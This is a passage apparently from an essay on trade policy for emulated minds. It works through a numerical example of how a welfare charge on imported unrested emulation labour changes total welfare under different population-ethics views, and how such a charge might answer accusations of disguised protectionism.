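Suppose a lax jurisdiction exports 100 hours of unrested work, and a penalty has these effects:

- 40 hours are still exported, but the workers now get rest.
- 20 hours move to the home market, still without rest.
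- 40 hours are no longer worked there. Emulations in member countries do 30 of them, with rest, and nobody does the other 10.

Suppose an hour of work with proper rest is worth +2 to the worker. An hour without rest might be worth −1 if the worker's life is not worth living, or +1 if it is. The table shows the total change in welfare.

| Whose welfare counts | Unrested hour worth −1 | Unrested hour worth +1 |
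|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including workers who might never exist | +220 | +60 |
| Existing workers only, if the employer deletes those it no longer needs | +160 | 0 |
| Existing workers only, if the employer just stops making new copies | +120 | +40 |

If lives without rest are bad, the penalty helps the workers in every row of the table. If those lives are worth living, the answer depends partly on a dispute in population ethics. The first row uses the total view, which counts creating a good life as a gain and failing to create one as a loss. The other two rows use a person-affecting view, on which failing to create someone harms nobody. On that view, deleting existing workers cancels the whole benefit of giving others rest.

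A strict person-affecting view also gives the penalty no credit for preventing miserable lives. That seems wrong, and it conflicts with Bostrom and Shulman's warning against creating miserable minds. Copying complicates the question further because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is the same person, an employer that stops making copies may be taking something from someone who already exists.

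The results also depend on how employers respond. If the workers who do the 40 hours of continued exports still get no rest, the right-hand column becomes +20, −40 and 0. A country-level tariff could easily have this effect if the government refused to change its law, because the tariff applies regardless of how each employer behaves. A product-level charge looks better for the workers, provided inspectors could verify that conditions had improved.

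A club could also reduce deletions by announcing the charge early, letting employers wind down gradually, and offering to store the files of workers they no longer wanted. Somebody would still have to decide when to restart those workers and who would pay.

### The charge of disguised protectionism

A welfare charge would protect domestic companies as well as emulations, so exporters would have reason to question its purpose. The British government told the Commons committee that developing countries fear rich ones will use animal welfare standards as an excuse for protectionism.

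Motives are often mixed. Alongside its arguments about cruelty to sows, the Center for a Humane Economy tells readers to "Fight China's takeover of U.S. agriculture." Its concern for pigs may be sincere, but appeals like this make it reasonable to suspect protectionism. A government that supports a charge for protectionist reasons can still help the emulated workers, but it may design the charge to keep out competitors who treat their workers well.

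A country accused of protectionism can reply that it applies the same rule at home. Britain's stall ban clearly passes this test, since it burdened British farmers and left imports alone. Proposition 12 also looks fairly free of protectionism, because California has few pork producers to protect. A country with a large emulation industry would find it harder to convince exporters that it wasn't protecting its own companies. Even a rule that applies equally to everyone can favor companies that already comply, so a government should be able to explain why each requirement matters to the workers.

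A government could also spend the revenue on emulations. In the earlier example, a lax jurisdiction's exporters owed the club $750 million a year. At $1.00 per subjective hour, that would pay for 750 million hours of leisure or retirement. If members gave the money to their own companies instead, exporters could fairly call the charge protectionist, and they might say the same of the EU's plan to spend some CBAM revenue on European industry.

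A club would struggle to get the money to workers in a lax jurisdiction, because their employer could take it or cut its own spending on them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving copies of early AI systems so that society can later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety. A club could similarly keep the files of emulations that lost their work because of the penalty, and run them later at its own expense. As with payments to governments, it would have to exclude emulations created after it announced the scheme.

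The charge is meant to make employers improve conditions, and its revenue would shrink as they did. Members should avoid relying on that revenue for permanent programs, since doing so would give them a financial reason to let the mistreatment continue.

Giving credit for equivalent foreign standards may be the most convincing answer to the accusation, because exporters that protect their workers in a different way would not have to pay the charge. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, told the Commons committee that Sweden gave pigs more space than Britain did and banned the crates in which sows give birth, yet produced pig meat more cheaply. An import rule that accepted only British methods could have kept out meat from better-treated pigs.
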